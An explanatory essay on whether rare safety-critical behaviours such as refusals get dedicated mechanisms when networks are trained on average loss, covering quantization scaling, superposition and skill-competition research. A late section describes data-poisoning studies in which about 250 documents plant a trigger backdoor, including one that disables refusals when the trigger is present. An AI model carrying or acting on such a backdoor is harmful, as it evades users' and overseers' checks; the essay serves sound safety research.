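# Whether rare but safety-critical behaviors get dedicated mechanisms when networks are trained on average loss

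## What is being asked

A neural network learns by reducing its average error over a very large collection of examples, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Many of the situations that matter most for the safety of an AI system are rare, such as a request for help with a weapon, a user in a mental health crisis, or a command that would delete data nobody can restore. It is an open question whether a network develops dedicated mechanisms for these cases, handles them with the mechanisms it uses for everything else, or learns only a narrow correction that works for the kinds of examples its developers thought to include.

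Suppose a chat assistant answers millions of ordinary requests and very rarely gets one for help making something that could kill many people, which it should decline. Suppose also that it has declined every such request so far. It may understand harm in a way that would carry over to any wording or language, or it may only be sensitive to a few typical phrasings. As long as the requests resemble the training examples, nobody can tell which is true from its responses alone.

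### How the model learns

A network is a long chain of numerical operations whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The loss is a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. Gradient descent calculates which way a tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss on the current batch of examples, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. A kind of example that almost never appears in a batch therefore has almost no effect of its own on the parameters.

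Developers then run a much shorter training stage on examples they choose. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this stage that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. Declining a request is usually called refusal.

### The arithmetic of an average

Number the situations a model can meet from 1 to *n*. Let *p* be how often each occurs, as a fraction of the whole, and *ℓ* the model's average loss when it does. The expected loss is

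*L* = *p*₁*ℓ*₁ + *p*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ

Suppose each failure counts as a loss of 1 and each success as 0. The assistant fails on 5% of ordinary requests, and the dangerous request makes up one sample in ten million. The expected loss is about 0.0500001 if the assistant always fails on the dangerous request and 0.05 if it never does. Lowering the failure rate by one percentage point on a type of request that makes up 1% of the total would reduce the expected loss by 0.0001, a thousand times as much as eliminating every failure on the dangerous request.

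The comparison measures a behavior's loss weight, which is its frequency multiplied by the loss it saves per occurrence. The loss saved per occurrence can be larger than 1 in real training because language models are trained on a logarithmic loss, but a very rare behavior still has a tiny loss weight. A model that gave the right next word a probability of one in a billion would incur a loss of about 21 on that word. For a behavior with a frequency of one in ten million, saving all of that loss would give a loss weight of only about 0.000002. The formula also has no term for harm, so unless someone adds one, a failed refusal and a failed limerick are both weighted only by frequency and loss.

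Users are affected by the model's individual responses, rather than its average performance. A service that handled a billion requests a day would receive a one-in-ten-million request about a hundred times daily. That scale is realistic, since people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

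Rare behaviors are also hard to find by testing. The chance that *n* random samples contain at least one case of a behavior with frequency *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly 10% for a million samples and a one-in-ten-million behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of replaying past conversations with a new model, and puts the method's lower limit at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. In a companion post, OpenAI calculated that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once only if its true rate is at least about 0.003%. By the same rule, the one-in-ten-million behavior would take some 30 million samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries.

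Some things that people call rare are much more common than the request in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages (one in 2,000) contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, which makes them thousands of times as common as that request. It estimates that 0.01% (one in 10,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which makes them a thousand times as common. The frequency that matters for learning is the frequency in training, which developers can raise on purpose.

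*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that average loss on a test set may be the wrong measure where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) defined a high-stakes setting as one with an average-case measure of success and, separately, a notion of catastrophic failure that the model must avoid. The gap between the two is easy to reproduce on a small scale. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a learner a choice between a safe option and a risky one that usually gave a higher reward but ended in catastrophe one time in ten. Training on average reward taught it to choose the risky option.

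### Looking inside

Describing a network's mechanism for a behavior requires a few terms from interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being written in French. Features are often directions in that space. The further the activations lie along a feature's direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the best-known example, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen".

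Researchers study features with two basic tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Ablation means removing an internal part or direction and observing which behavior changes. Ablation supports stronger claims, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a six-level scale and place a successful probe near the bottom. A failed probe can also mislead. When a network stores two features at opposite ends of a single dimension, a linear probe recovers at most half of the variance of each, however rare they are, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough.

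These tools have had some success with refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) summarizes earlier work finding that, in many models, ablating certain directions suppresses refusal and adding them induces it.

### Four possible outcomes

The assistant may handle its one dangerous request with general structure, meaning internal parts that serve many behaviors and work across varied inputs. The parts that register harm would then also help it follow a crime novel.

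Or the network may have a dedicated mechanism for refusal, made of parts that do little else, so that ablating them would remove refusal without affecting its French or arithmetic. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports candidate circuits of this kind, containing under 1% of the parameters, in three models.

A patch is a narrow learned change that works on the forms of a request in the training data and fails on others. The last possibility is that the network has learned nothing specific to the case and treats the request like the ordinary request it most resembles. For a helpful assistant, that usually means answering it.

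Elhage and colleagues describe a list similar to this one for single features. In their small trained networks, a feature goes unlearned, shares its space with other features, or gets its own dimension. Their list has no counterpart to a patch, because "patch" describes the range of inputs over which a behavior holds, not where in the network the behavior is located. A patch may also be a dedicated mechanism with a narrow trigger.

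"Dedicated" and "robust" are different properties, though people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. A fire alarm with its own battery has a dedicated power source, but it fails when that battery dies. A model's command of grammar is shared across nearly everything it does, and it survives almost any rewording. Shared mechanisms can also fail, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features, each present one time in a thousand, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The total expected error is two in a million, against one in a thousand if the network gives the dimension to one feature and drops the other. But when both features are present, they cancel and neither appears in the readout, so the shared code always fails on that combination despite its low average error.

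### The argument, and the case against it

The argument that rare safety behaviors end up thin has four steps.

1. Training rewards behaviors by loss weight.
2. Safety-critical behaviors have little loss weight.
3. No theorem forces a network to have internal structure for situations in which its performance is hardly tested.
4. So these behaviors get patches.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks acquire knowledge in discrete chunks, the most frequently used first. The idea that training rewards behaviors according to their weight in the loss owes much to this paper. If training resembles everyday use, the arithmetic above implies that safety-critical behaviors have little weight in the loss.

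The step about theorems concerns necessity theorems, proofs that any agent performing well enough must carry certain information or structure. If "well enough" refers to average performance, an agent can fail completely in a one-in-ten-million situation, lose only one ten-millionth of its average score, and still satisfy a condition that allows any realistic margin for error. The proof then doesn't establish what the agent must carry for that situation.

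Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion. They remove reasons to expect a good mechanism, but they are as consistent with no mechanism at all as with a patch. To predict a patch, we must add safety fine-tuning and assume that gradient descent fits a modest set of examples with the smallest sufficient change. That assumption is plausible but unproven. Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing the underlying representations. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) classify these accounts as hypotheses still tied to particular models and interventions.

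Someone could accept every number so far and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that whole requests are the wrong unit to count. Nearly every request is rare if it is described in enough detail. Models routinely handle sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, because those sentences are made of common parts. A dangerous request is also made of common parts, such as some chemistry, a person who means to hurt others, and a situation in which the decent reply is to refuse. All of these are common in novels, news reports and court records.

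Suppose that the concept of one person meaning to harm another helps prediction in one passage out of a thousand, and saves as much loss each time as a correct refusal would. Its loss weight is then ten thousand times that of the dangerous request, and the network can reuse the concept when handling the request. Safety fine-tuning only has to connect an existing recognition of harm to an existing way of declining. That connection may be tiny and still work across as wide a range of cases as the parts it joins. On this view, a small change to the parameters doesn't imply a shallow result. The lack of a theorem showing that networks must learn such a mechanism also matters little, since they learn a great deal that no theorem requires.

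Some findings lean this way. In *SafeEvo*'s tests, models with only pretraining already refuse 15% to 48% of harmful queries. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) concludes that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety share a commitment to refuse, and later layers specify the type of refusal. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

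The borrowing view is most open to challenge on the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. *Risk and Refusal* notes that these appear to be separable processes, so a model that learned the connection on some wordings could recognize the harm in an unfamiliar one and comply anyway. In that case, the model would recognize harm using general structure but connect it to refusal through a patch that covers only familiar wordings.

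The rival views lead to different predictions. If refusal relies on general structure throughout, it should become more reliable as a model's general understanding improves, even without more safety examples, and it should extend to languages and formats that were absent from fine-tuning. If the link between recognizing harm and refusing is a patch, refusal should fail on unfamiliar forms of harmful requests, even when a probe can still detect the harm in the model's activations.

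## How frequency decides what is learned first and how much capacity it gets

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues makes precise the claim that training rewards behaviors according to their loss weight. They call the discrete chunks of knowledge in a network "quanta", which we will call skills. Examples include continuing a numbered list and recalling the capital of France.

The model rests on three hypotheses. Prediction breaks down into separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so the *k*th most common skill has the frequency

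*p*ₖ = 1 / (ζ(α+1) · *k*ᵅ⁺¹)

Here α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the frequencies fall off, and ζ(α+1) makes them add up to 1. If α is 1, the tenth skill comes up a hundredth as often as the first.

### From frequency to loss

To turn this into a loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that each sample depends on a single skill. The network has an average loss of *a* on samples whose skill it has learned and a higher average loss, *b*, on all the others. Once it has the first *n* skills, its expected loss is

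*L*ₙ = *a*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) + *b*(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

Because the frequencies add up to 1, this equals *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the total frequency of everything the network hasn't learned. Replacing that last sum with an integral gives

*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) / (α · ζ(α+1) · *n*ᵅ)

So the remaining loss falls smoothly as the network learns more skills, even though it learns each skill all at once. In real networks, loss also falls smoothly as size increases.

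In the derivation, frequency alone decides which skills are learned first, but only because every skill has the same saving per use, *b* − *a*. In general, the order depends on loss weight, which is frequency times saving per use. A skill that is half as common as another but saves four times as much loss per use should therefore be learned first.

When α is small, the remaining loss falls slowly as a network learns more skills. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in the openly available Pythia language models. With that value, a network that learns ten times as many skills reduces its remaining loss by only 17%. To learn skills ten times rarer than its current rarest, it must learn about 8.4 times as many skills in total. Under the model's assumption that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the network must also be about 8.4 times as large.

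Data imposes a separate limit. Suppose a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. In a training set of *D* samples, the rarest skill it can learn is then the one for which

*D* · *p*ₙ = τ

If a network trains on a billion samples and needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, the skill must appear at least once per million samples. A skill that appears once per hundred million samples comes up only ten times, so the network would need a hundred times more data to learn it. The dangerous request in the earlier example appears once per ten million samples, or a hundred times in total, so the network would need ten times more data.

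The same calculation is less discouraging at the scale of actual pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a threshold of 1,000 uses would put the cutoff at one use per 300 million tokens. But that threshold is made up, and the true number presumably varies a great deal between skills.

### A test with parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tried the model on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks whose frequencies they could set. The first 500 bits of each input identified the subtask, and the remaining 100 were the data. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three data bits, and the network had to answer whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The researchers set α to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

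The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. They learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and each subtask had a rough minimum amount of data below which a network didn't learn it at all. The average loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly, so someone who watched only the average couldn't have told that the network was still guessing on the rare ones. The order was noisier when the researchers varied network size instead of the amount of data. They suspect that a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

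Parity suits the theory unusually well because it has two properties that language lacks. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, so there is little room for gradual progress. The subtasks also use separately chosen bits, so learning one helps little with another.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* repeats the exercise with 64 two-bit parity problems. The correlation between a problem's frequency and how late the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering by frequency. This correlation is strong, but frequency doesn't fully explain the order, even though the problems were equally difficult.

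### The weaker evidence from language models

The results for language models are much less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary). The loss fell sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they take to mean that several skills contribute to the prediction. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might explain the curves more simply.

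They then tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it.

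If most tokens depend on several skills, the quantization model is compatible with the borrowing view from the previous section, in which the network handles a rare request using only common skills. The quantization model implies only that the network will learn skills unique to rare situations late or never.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order of learning in larger models. They tested copies of models from four families, saved throughout training, on 91 simple tasks. The models learned to copy text early, followed by tasks such as changing a word to capitals, then facts and translation, and finally multistep problems. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even between one model trained mostly on code and another trained on ordinary language. If frequency alone decided the order, one would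 expect such different data to change it more. However, the agreement depends on counting a task as learned when a model reaches a fixed accuracy. It drops substantially if the threshold is instead a fraction of each model's own best score.

Some of the tasks combined two others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. The combined task usually emerged no earlier than either of its parts (54 of 76 cases), but it came before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

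### Competition between skills

In the quantization model, each skill is learned independently, and under the simplest assumption, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Physics of Skill Learning*, 2025) trained a small network on two parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other, and found that the rarer one took only about twice as long. Progress on the rarer problem sped up just as the network finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

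The explanation lies in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, the size of each change is proportional to the gradient, so a skill that appears a tenth as often gets updates a tenth as large and takes roughly ten times as long to learn. Another optimizer, SignGD, uses only the sign of each number in the gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. While the network is still learning the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, that gradient vanishes and the rare skill gets full-size updates. In a simplified model with SignGD, the rare skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Adam, which most of these experiments used, falls somewhere in between.

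Liu and colleagues summarize the competition in one equation. Let *u* be the part of a skill that the network hasn't learned yet, starting at 1. Then

rate at which *u*ᵢ falls = η · *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *N*₀)

where η is the overall speed of learning and *N*₀ stands for effort wasted on noise. Each skill's share of the learning is its own unfinished business, weighted by frequency, divided by everybody's. By the time the network has learned half of a skill with a tenth of the frequency, only about 0.1% of the common skill is left to learn.

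The domino effect helps with uncommon skills, but much less with those needed only once in ten million examples. Solving the equation for the learning time gives a term proportional to *N*₀/*p*ᵢ, which hardly matters for a moderately rare skill but dominates the learning time for a sufficiently rare one. Beyond that point, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Noisy gradients, small batches and high learning rates all increase *N*₀.

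Skills compete like this only if they share parameters. Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, the second of which was zero 99% of the time. Ordinary networks learned to square the first number before the second. When the researchers gave each number its own parameters, the networks no longer learned the two skills one after the other. A dedicated mechanism would thus protect a rare skill during training. But the researchers divided the parameters themselves, and they point out that nobody knows in advance how to divide up something like language.

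### Prerequisites

Frequency also matters less when one skill builds on another. Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally frequent parity problems, two that used two bits each and a third that used all four of those bits. The network learned the third immediately after the other two. When they replaced the third with an equally large problem on four unrelated bits, learning it took far longer. They also simulated a chain of three skills in which the first was the rarest and the last was the most frequent. The first skill was still learned first because the others depended on it.

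*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* gives the time needed to acquire a skill as proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that require the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. A skill that is a thousand times rarer than another can therefore take the same time to acquire if it is also a thousand times easier to learn. Refusing a rare harmful request might well be easy to learn in this way if the network already recognizes harm and knows how to decline.

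An experiment in the same paper should temper that hope. It used pairs of problems in which the solution to a "child" could build on the solution to its "parent". When children came up 1.1 times as often as parents, networks learned the parents first. With the same problems but children coming up five times as often, networks learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parent's solution.

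If the same is true of safety training, adding many examples of a special case could lead the network to learn it as a shortcut instead of building it on the general skill, and such a shortcut would probably be a patch. This is still speculation, because the experiment used strings of bits and the paper doesn't test its theory on large language models.

The paper includes one small example of a rare computation going wrong in a more natural task. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned to write numbers out in English from only 300 examples. Its accuracy was 84.9% on a balanced test set, but 61.7% on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, for which the training data gave little evidence. Training the same network to match intermediate steps from a hand-written program raised its accuracy on these numbers to 89.0%. The network evidently had room for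 the missing computation but didn't learn it from the 300 examples alone.

### Why small networks forget rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small networks can fail to learn rare tasks even with unlimited data, including tasks they could learn if trained on nothing else.

They prove that when a simplified network must handle a mixture of tasks, each depending on several features, and has room for only *N* features, the lowest expected loss comes from keeping the *N* with the greatest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of the task times the feature's strength, which is how much it reduces the network's error on that task. Utility is therefore the same as loss weight, so the first premise of the argument is a theorem in this setting.

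Suppose one task makes up 10% of the data and another makes up 1%, and the features in each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying strength by frequency gives utilities of 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006 for the common task, and 0.01 for the rare task's best feature. A network with room for three features learns only features of the common task, because even the third, a minor refinement, has a higher utility than the most important feature of the rare task. A network with room for four would also learn the rare task's best feature. If errors on the rare task counted twenty times as much, that feature would have a utility of 0.2 and would be learned first.

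The theorem describes the best possible allocation. To study how training reaches it, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented it in one large batch, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so they kept part of what they had learned about the rare task and added to it with each batch.

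The researchers then tested this in actual language models, using the training pipeline of the open model OLMo. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, at frequencies from about 1 in 130 down to about 1 in 40 million. At the lowest frequency, an example appeared once every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks, and models learned more frequent tasks earlier. At the same overall frequency, models did worse when the examples came in widely spaced clumps.

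The researchers held half of the possible examples out of training so they could distinguish learning the task from memorizing its examples. Larger models did better on these unseen examples too. On the harder task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, only larger models that saw the task often moved from memorizing examples to solving new ones. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of whether rarity produces patches, and it suggests that a network can reduce its loss on a rare task by memorizing examples without ever finding the general rule. However, the tasks were three-token puzzles with no natural connection to the rest of the text, and Huang and colleagues caution that more extreme frequencies and larger models may behave differently.

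They suggest that making a task more frequent may be cheaper than making the model larger. Increasing the weight of rare examples automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model, they weighted each token by its current loss because they expected rare skills to have high losses. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps sped up training. Continuing for longer reduced the benefit or slowed training, probably because unpredictable noise also has a high loss but contains nothing to learn.

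### How features share space

So far, a feature has either had a place in the network or not. Real networks can also squeeze in more features than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. If *w*ᵢ is the direction that the network gives to feature *i*, with a length that reflects how strongly the network represents it, then

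*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / [(*w*ᵢ · *w*₁)² + (*w*ᵢ · *w*₂)² + …]

The dot products in the denominator measure how much the feature overlaps with every feature, including itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three spread evenly around a plane have 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

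Training to reduce the loss then means dividing limited capacity among features. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for every feature that shares space, since otherwise the network could do better by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ when the feature is already fully represented. The network drops a feature if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less than λ. Features between these two cases share dimensions.

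The in-between range widens as features become sparser, meaning they are active less often. Scherlis and colleagues measure sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from a few large values. In their model, features never share a dimension if their kurtosis is 3, the value for a bell curve, or lower. A feature that is zero except one time in 200, when it takes a fixed positive or negative value, has a kurtosis of 200. If all the features are like that, a feature needs an importance of more than λ to get its own dimension, but only about λ/100 to get a share of one.

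Rarity therefore has two opposing effects. Representing a rare feature reduces expected loss less, so the network is more likely to drop it. But rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can represent one more with little added loss. The calculation treats importance and sparsity as separate settings and makes all features equally sparse, so it can't determine which effect is larger for a feature much rarer than the others. It does suggest that rare features are more likely to share capacity than one might guess from the ranking by loss weight alone.

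Features that share storage interfere with each other when they occur together, as with the two features in the previous section that cancel when both are present. Dangerous situations are often unusual combinations of ordinary things, and this kind of storage handles such combinations worst.

Capacity is a geometric measure, as Shi and colleagues emphasize, and a high value doesn't establish that the network uses the feature. Sharing also doesn't always mean that the network lacked space. They cite work in which single neurons came to respond to several features just because of random initialization, even though the networks had enough room to give each feature its own dimension.

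Researchers can't list all the features in a trained model and compute their capacities, so Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use an indirect measure in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They look for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, reasoning that a neuron devoted to one feature should have a counterpart in the other models, while a neuron that mixes several unrelated features won't. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total number of neurons. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by about 60%.

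Their explanation is another budgeting model, in which the most important features get cleanly separated neurons and a long tail of less important features remains mixed together. In this account, larger models separate more of the tail. In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons responded more to specialized material such as code and mathematics. One neuron picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from a collection of programs in several languages.

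In larger models, then, some fairly specialized features do get their own neurons, though the boundary between features that do and features that don't moves more slowly than model size grows. JavaScript is also far more common in training data than requests for help with a weapon. The method counts only single neurons, so it could miss a distinct feature that is spread across many neurons, as the directions linked to refusal usually are.

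## What counts as rare in training

The argument's second premise is that safety-critical behaviors carry little weight in the average loss because the situations that call for them are rare. But a situation that is rare in one sense of the word can be common in another.

So far, "rare" has meant a small share of the data, but it can also mean a small number of examples. Within a single training run the two are equivalent, since the number of examples is the share times the size of the dataset. But the data threshold in the quantization model depends on the number, so a larger dataset can include enough examples of a situation for the network to learn it, even if the situation's share stays the same.

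How often something occurs also depends on the stage of training. Suppose developers write 1,000 versions of the dangerous request from the first section, each followed by a refusal, and include them in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples. The request then appears in one in a hundred examples, up from one in ten million requests in everyday use. Always failing on it would add 0.01 to the expected loss at this stage, compared with 0.0000001 in everyday use.

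Finally, a situation can be rare because the model's own behavior seldom leads to it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards and penalties for what it does. If an agent has the chance to delete a customer's backups in one task out of a thousand, and does so once in every ten thousand chances, it is penalized for this about once in ten million tasks. Training therefore teaches it almost nothing about the mistake or how to recover from it. Likewise, a model that nearly always refuses from its first words gets little practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer.

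### Refusals, disguised requests and emergencies

Plain refusals are not rare in the training that produces them, because developers deliberately include a much higher share of openly harmful requests in safety fine-tuning than a model would meet in everyday use. The second premise is therefore false for plain refusals at that stage, and if they turn out to rest on a thin mechanism, a shortage of examples isn't the reason.

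Unusual adversarial inputs are harmful requests in a form that developers didn't anticipate. A given form often has no training examples, because people invent many of them after training ends. A model can handle these requests only by generalizing from the forms it has seen. Fine-tuning may do little to encourage this, because once a model refuses every plainly worded harmful request in the data, its loss on those requests is close to zero whether it has learned a broad rule or a narrow one.

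A behavior can appear in every fine-tuning example and still stay tied to one kind of input. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a small language model on math problems whose final answers were all boxed. On questions about other subjects, such as gift advice, the model boxed its answer only 10.3% of the time. The rate rose to 94.5% when each training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer. Boxed answers were equally common in both versions, so frequency can't account for the difference. What the sentence said may not fully account for it either, because a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised the rate to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain.

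Real emergencies are harder to classify as rare or common. Pretraining data contains plenty of writing about overdoses, fires and deleted databases, but the model only has to predict that text. It rarely has to decide what to do while a person's life or data is at risk. Developers can write or simulate such cases, though a simulation may lack the details that make a real emergency hard to recognize. Deciding what to do in an emergency is therefore probably rare in every sense above, even though the concepts involved are common.

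### How 250 documents can be enough

Research on data poisoning provides the clearest evidence that share and number have different effects. In data poisoning, someone adds documents to a model's training data to give it a hidden behavior. The behavior is called a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The baseline was about 20 training tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on much more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but didn't work at all with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of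 the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

These results fit a threshold on the number of examples, somewhere between 100 and 250, but not a threshold on their share of the training text. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them made up about 0.0014% of the smallest model's training text. Those 100 documents failed, even though their share was almost nine times the share that was enough for the largest model.

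Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have offset the effect of their extra training text. To check, Souly and colleagues trained some of the smaller models on half or double the baseline amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well. They also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the share of backdoor examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many backdoor examples the model had seen.

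The same was true in fine-tuning. The researchers taught a chat model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the model learned the exception. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, and usually when a similar phrase replaced the trigger. A model can therefore have a narrow gap in its refusals that tests without the trigger are unlikely to reveal.

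These findings suggest that a network can learn a behavior even when doing so barely lowers the average loss. Suppose that recognizing the trigger lowers the total loss on each document by 20, mostly on the first few words of gibberish, because after that the preceding gibberish is enough to predict more. Over 260 billion tokens, 250 such documents would lower the average loss per token by only about 0.00000002, yet the largest model learned the behavior.

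The ranking by loss weight could still be right. A large network may have room for behaviors low in the ranking, and linking a unique phrase to gibberish is presumably very easy to learn. But a low rank is weaker evidence than it seemed that a network will leave a behavior out.

The main limitation is that Souly and colleagues tested simple responses to distinctive triggers. They say it is an open question whether more complex behaviors need more examples. Learning to recognize when a chemistry question hides another purpose surely takes more than 250 examples if the model starts from scratch, but possibly far fewer if it already has the relevant concepts.

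The number of separate parameter updates may matter as well as the number of examples. When Souly and colleagues put more backdoor examples in each batch, the model had to see more of them before the backdoor worked. They suspect a model needs a certain number of successive updates. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models did worse on a rare task when its examples came in widely spaced clumps.

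A failed backdoor is also consistent with the idea that a minimum number of training examples is needed. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) mentions early tests of the Apertus models. Their pretraining data included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the models reply in German after a trigger. The models didn't do so reliably, and the researchers think the small number of examples is a plausible reason.

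### Why it helps to be distinctive

The optimizer affects how far rare examples fall behind common ones. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and sorted the tokens it had to predict by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. With plain gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still above its starting value after 15,000 steps. With Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, the loss fell in every group.

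They found the same pattern in images of handwritten digits. Half of the images belonged to 10 common classes with about 5,000 images each, and the other half to 10,240 rare classes with five images each. The researchers made the rare classes by adding small barcodes to existing digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam improved on both. When they trained a network on the barcoded images alone, gradient descent learned them within 200 steps, so the images weren't difficult in themselves.

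A simplified model shows why. Give each class its own parameter, which starts at 1 and should reach 0. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the amount left to learn is

(1 − *απ*)ᵗ

where *π* is the frequency of the class and *α* is the step size. With a step size of 1, ten steps leave about 0.1% of the error for a class that makes up half of the data, but 99% for a class that makes up a thousandth. Much larger steps would make the updates for the common class unstable. SignGD again avoids the problem, and Adam behaves similarly in these experiments.

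Kunstner and colleagues also studied how the similarity of examples affects learning. In a linear model, training on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their inputs. If the examples in a class resemble each other, training on one improves the output for the rest, so a class with 5,000 examples learns much faster than a class with five. If all the examples are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other), training on one has almost no effect on the others, and gradient descent learns each at the same speed regardless of its class. The gap between common and rare classes then disappears, but only because the common classes learn more slowly.

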